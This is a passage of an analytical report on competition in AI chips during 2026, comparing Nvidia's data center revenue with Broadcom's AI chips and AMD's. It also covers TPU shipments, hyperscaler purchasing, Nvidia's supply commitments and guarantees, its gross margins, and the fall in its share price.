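Broadcom's results give the best indication of how quickly in-house chips are growing, because its customers include Google and Meta. Its AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in the three months to July, more than triple that of a year earlier (권, 2026, *'엔비디아 라이벌' 브로드컴, 3분기 매출 40조…4분기 전망은 기대 하회*). Over the equivalent quarter, Nvidia's data center revenue grew 117% (NVIDIA, 2026), and AMD's slightly more than doubled (AMD, 2026).

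| | Mid-2025 revenue | Share of the three | Mid-2026 revenue | Share of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, data center | $41.0 billion | 83% | $89.0 billion | 79% |
| Broadcom, AI chips | $5.2 billion | 11% | $16.7 billion | 15% |
| AMD, data center | $3.2 billion | 6% | $6.7 billion | 6% |

Nvidia's share fell by about four percentage points, and Broadcom gained nearly all of it. AMD's share hardly changed. But Nvidia still received about 76% of the extra money customers spent with the three companies, because its share was so high to begin with.

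The comparison is imperfect because Broadcom's AI revenue includes networking chips, some of which go into other companies' systems, including AMD's Helios racks. It also leaves out in-house chips that Broadcom has no part in. Amazon's chip business alone brings in more than $5 billion a quarter, although that includes ordinary processors.

Broadcom expected AI chip revenue of $21.7 billion for the following quarter, up 236% in a year. If it achieved that, Nvidia's data center revenue would be about five times Broadcom's AI revenue, down from about eight times a year earlier.

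TPU shipments have also jumped. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing power grew faster, doubling to the equivalent of 2 million H100s (Nvidia's 2022 accelerator), because Google was moving to a more powerful model. The average TPU therefore matched about 2.5 H100s, up from about 2.1 the quarter before.

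TPU shipments grew much faster than the rest of the market had been growing. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimated that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or about 26% a quarter. If the whole market stayed on that trend while TPU shipments doubled, the TPU's share of new computing power would have risen by about 60%, for example from 20% to 32%. One quarter can be misleading, however, because Google may have received a large batch that it will install over several months.

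Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing power than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon at the end of 2025, and attributed this to Google's own chips, called TPUs. Nvidia once had little competition in pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, has said that TPUs handle nearly all of Anthropic's pretraining.

### Are the largest cloud companies buying less?

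Hyperscalers, which have the best alternatives to Nvidia, are still buying much more from it. Nvidia's sales to them were $60.1 billion in the October quarter. Sales to its other data center customers, including neoclouds and industrial companies, were $47.5 billion, up 195% from a year earlier.

From those figures, sales to hyperscalers must have been about $35 billion a year earlier, so they grew by roughly 71%. Nvidia's other data center sales grew much faster, so the hyperscalers' share of its data center revenue fell from about 69% to 56%.

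One would expect this shift if Google, Amazon and others were meeting more of their needs with their own chips while still buying Nvidia's. But some of it is probably just a change in who places the order. Microsoft, for example, rents GPUs from neoclouds, and Nvidia presumably counts those GPUs as sales to the neoclouds.

The shift also makes Nvidia less dependent on its biggest customers. Epoch AI reported that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle accounted for about half of Nvidia's revenue from its main AI chips from 2023 to 2025. All five now have in-house chips, AMD's chips or both. Most neoclouds don't design chips, so they are less likely to become competitors. But many have borrowed heavily and may be less able to keep buying in a slump.

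Individual orders show the same pattern as the totals. Meta agreed to buy millions of Nvidia products days before it signed its 6-gigawatt agreement with AMD in February 2026. Oracle, Google and Microsoft were among the first companies to run Vera Rubin racks. Blackwood reports that Nvidia called the Vera Rubin rollout the fastest production increase in its history but didn't disclose how many racks it had shipped.

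### How Nvidia has responded

Nvidia has responded publicly by emphasizing demand and its next products. Colette Kress, its finance chief and now also its interim chief executive, said in November that "Vera Rubin is off to an explosive start", according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The August forecast was the first time Nvidia had told investors what to expect a full year ahead.

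Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments may be better evidence of its position than its executives' statements. If its revenue reached $720 billion in fiscal 2028, with gross margin at the low end of its latest forecast, its products would cost about $209 billion to make that year. The commitments could cover nearly two years of production at that rate.

Memory accounted for $160 billion of Nvidia's purchase commitments in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. These commitments could hurt AMD in particular, because its accelerators need more memory than Nvidia's. If demand drops, Nvidia may have to pay for parts it can't use.

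Nvidia invests in customers such as Anthropic and also guarantees some companies' obligations. Gerut reports that Nvidia could owe up to $108.5 billion if the companies it has backed fail to pay, mostly because of its support for a data center campus in Ohio. SB Energy is developing the campus, which will contain Nvidia hardware leased to OpenAI.

That maximum is about as much as Nvidia's data center business brings in each quarter, though Nvidia's actual losses would probably be much lower. It also means Nvidia's sales, like AMD's, may depend partly on help from the seller.

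Kress acknowledged in August that some people would call this circular financing, but said, "We see it differently." She argued that AI developers already had strong technology and customers, and that a lack of computing capacity limited their growth. This reasonably describes Anthropic in 2026, but it is less reassuring about what would happen if several of these companies ran short of money at once.

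Patel sees another motive for helping neoclouds. In an interview summarized by 龙 in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*, he said that Huang hated the idea of hyperscalers controlling all the computing. A GPU that Nvidia sells today to CoreWeave or Crusoe, another neocloud, gives customers an alternative to TPUs and Trainium for years. Nvidia can therefore use its scarce chips to build up competitors to its largest customers.

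Patel made a similar argument about AI models. Developers such as DeepSeek design their open models to run well on GPUs, and these models run poorly on TPUs. As long as many businesses use them, those businesses have a reason to rent GPUs. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the best-known website for sharing open models. The purchase would bring Nvidia closer to the people who build and use open models. This fits Patel's theory well, though Nvidia might have other reasons for the purchase.

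Nvidia can afford to do all this. It made $65.3 billion in profit in the October quarter, nearly five times AMD's total revenue, and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders.

### Has competition reduced Nvidia's profits?

Nvidia's gross margin fell by only 0.2 percentage points between July and October. The company expects a margin of 71% to 72% for the next quarter, which would be a larger drop.

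Rising costs are probably the main reason. Blackwood writes that Nvidia's rack systems combine parts with different costs, and that memory has become a concern. AMD also expects its adjusted gross margin to fall from 56% to about 55% as it ships a larger number of complete racks. If Nvidia were giving customers large discounts to keep them from switching to AMD, AMD would probably have to cut its own prices much more.

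At a 71.5% margin on $130 billion in revenue, Nvidia would still earn about $93 billion in gross profit, up from $87 billion in the October quarter, although the extra week accounts for most of the increase. The margin may recover once production of Vera Rubin settles down. If it kept falling while memory prices eased, competition would be a more likely cause.

### What share prices can and can't show

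Nvidia's share price is poor evidence that the company is losing to AMD, because investors sold most chip stocks that autumn. The PHLX index of semiconductor companies lost a quarter of its value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters reported in November that investors were worried about AI's financing and returns, and about political opposition to new data centers. These problems would also hurt AMD.

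AMD's and Nvidia's shares moved in opposite directions after their results. AMD's rose more than 7% in after-hours trading on 3 November, having fallen beforehand, according to JRJ's *AMD强势安抚华尔街AI焦虑* (2026). Nvidia's fell about 13% after its results two weeks later, AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) reports. These moves alone do not show that investors were switching from Nvidia to AMD.

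But Nvidia had other problems that month. CBS News reported that Huang resigned over a personal scandal on 12 November, five days before the results came out. AiSeek also mentions an accounting investigation by the US securities regulator. With a new chief executive, a forecast that was weak excluding the extra week, and a falling market, investors had reasons to sell Nvidia even if they didn't think AMD was about to overtake it.
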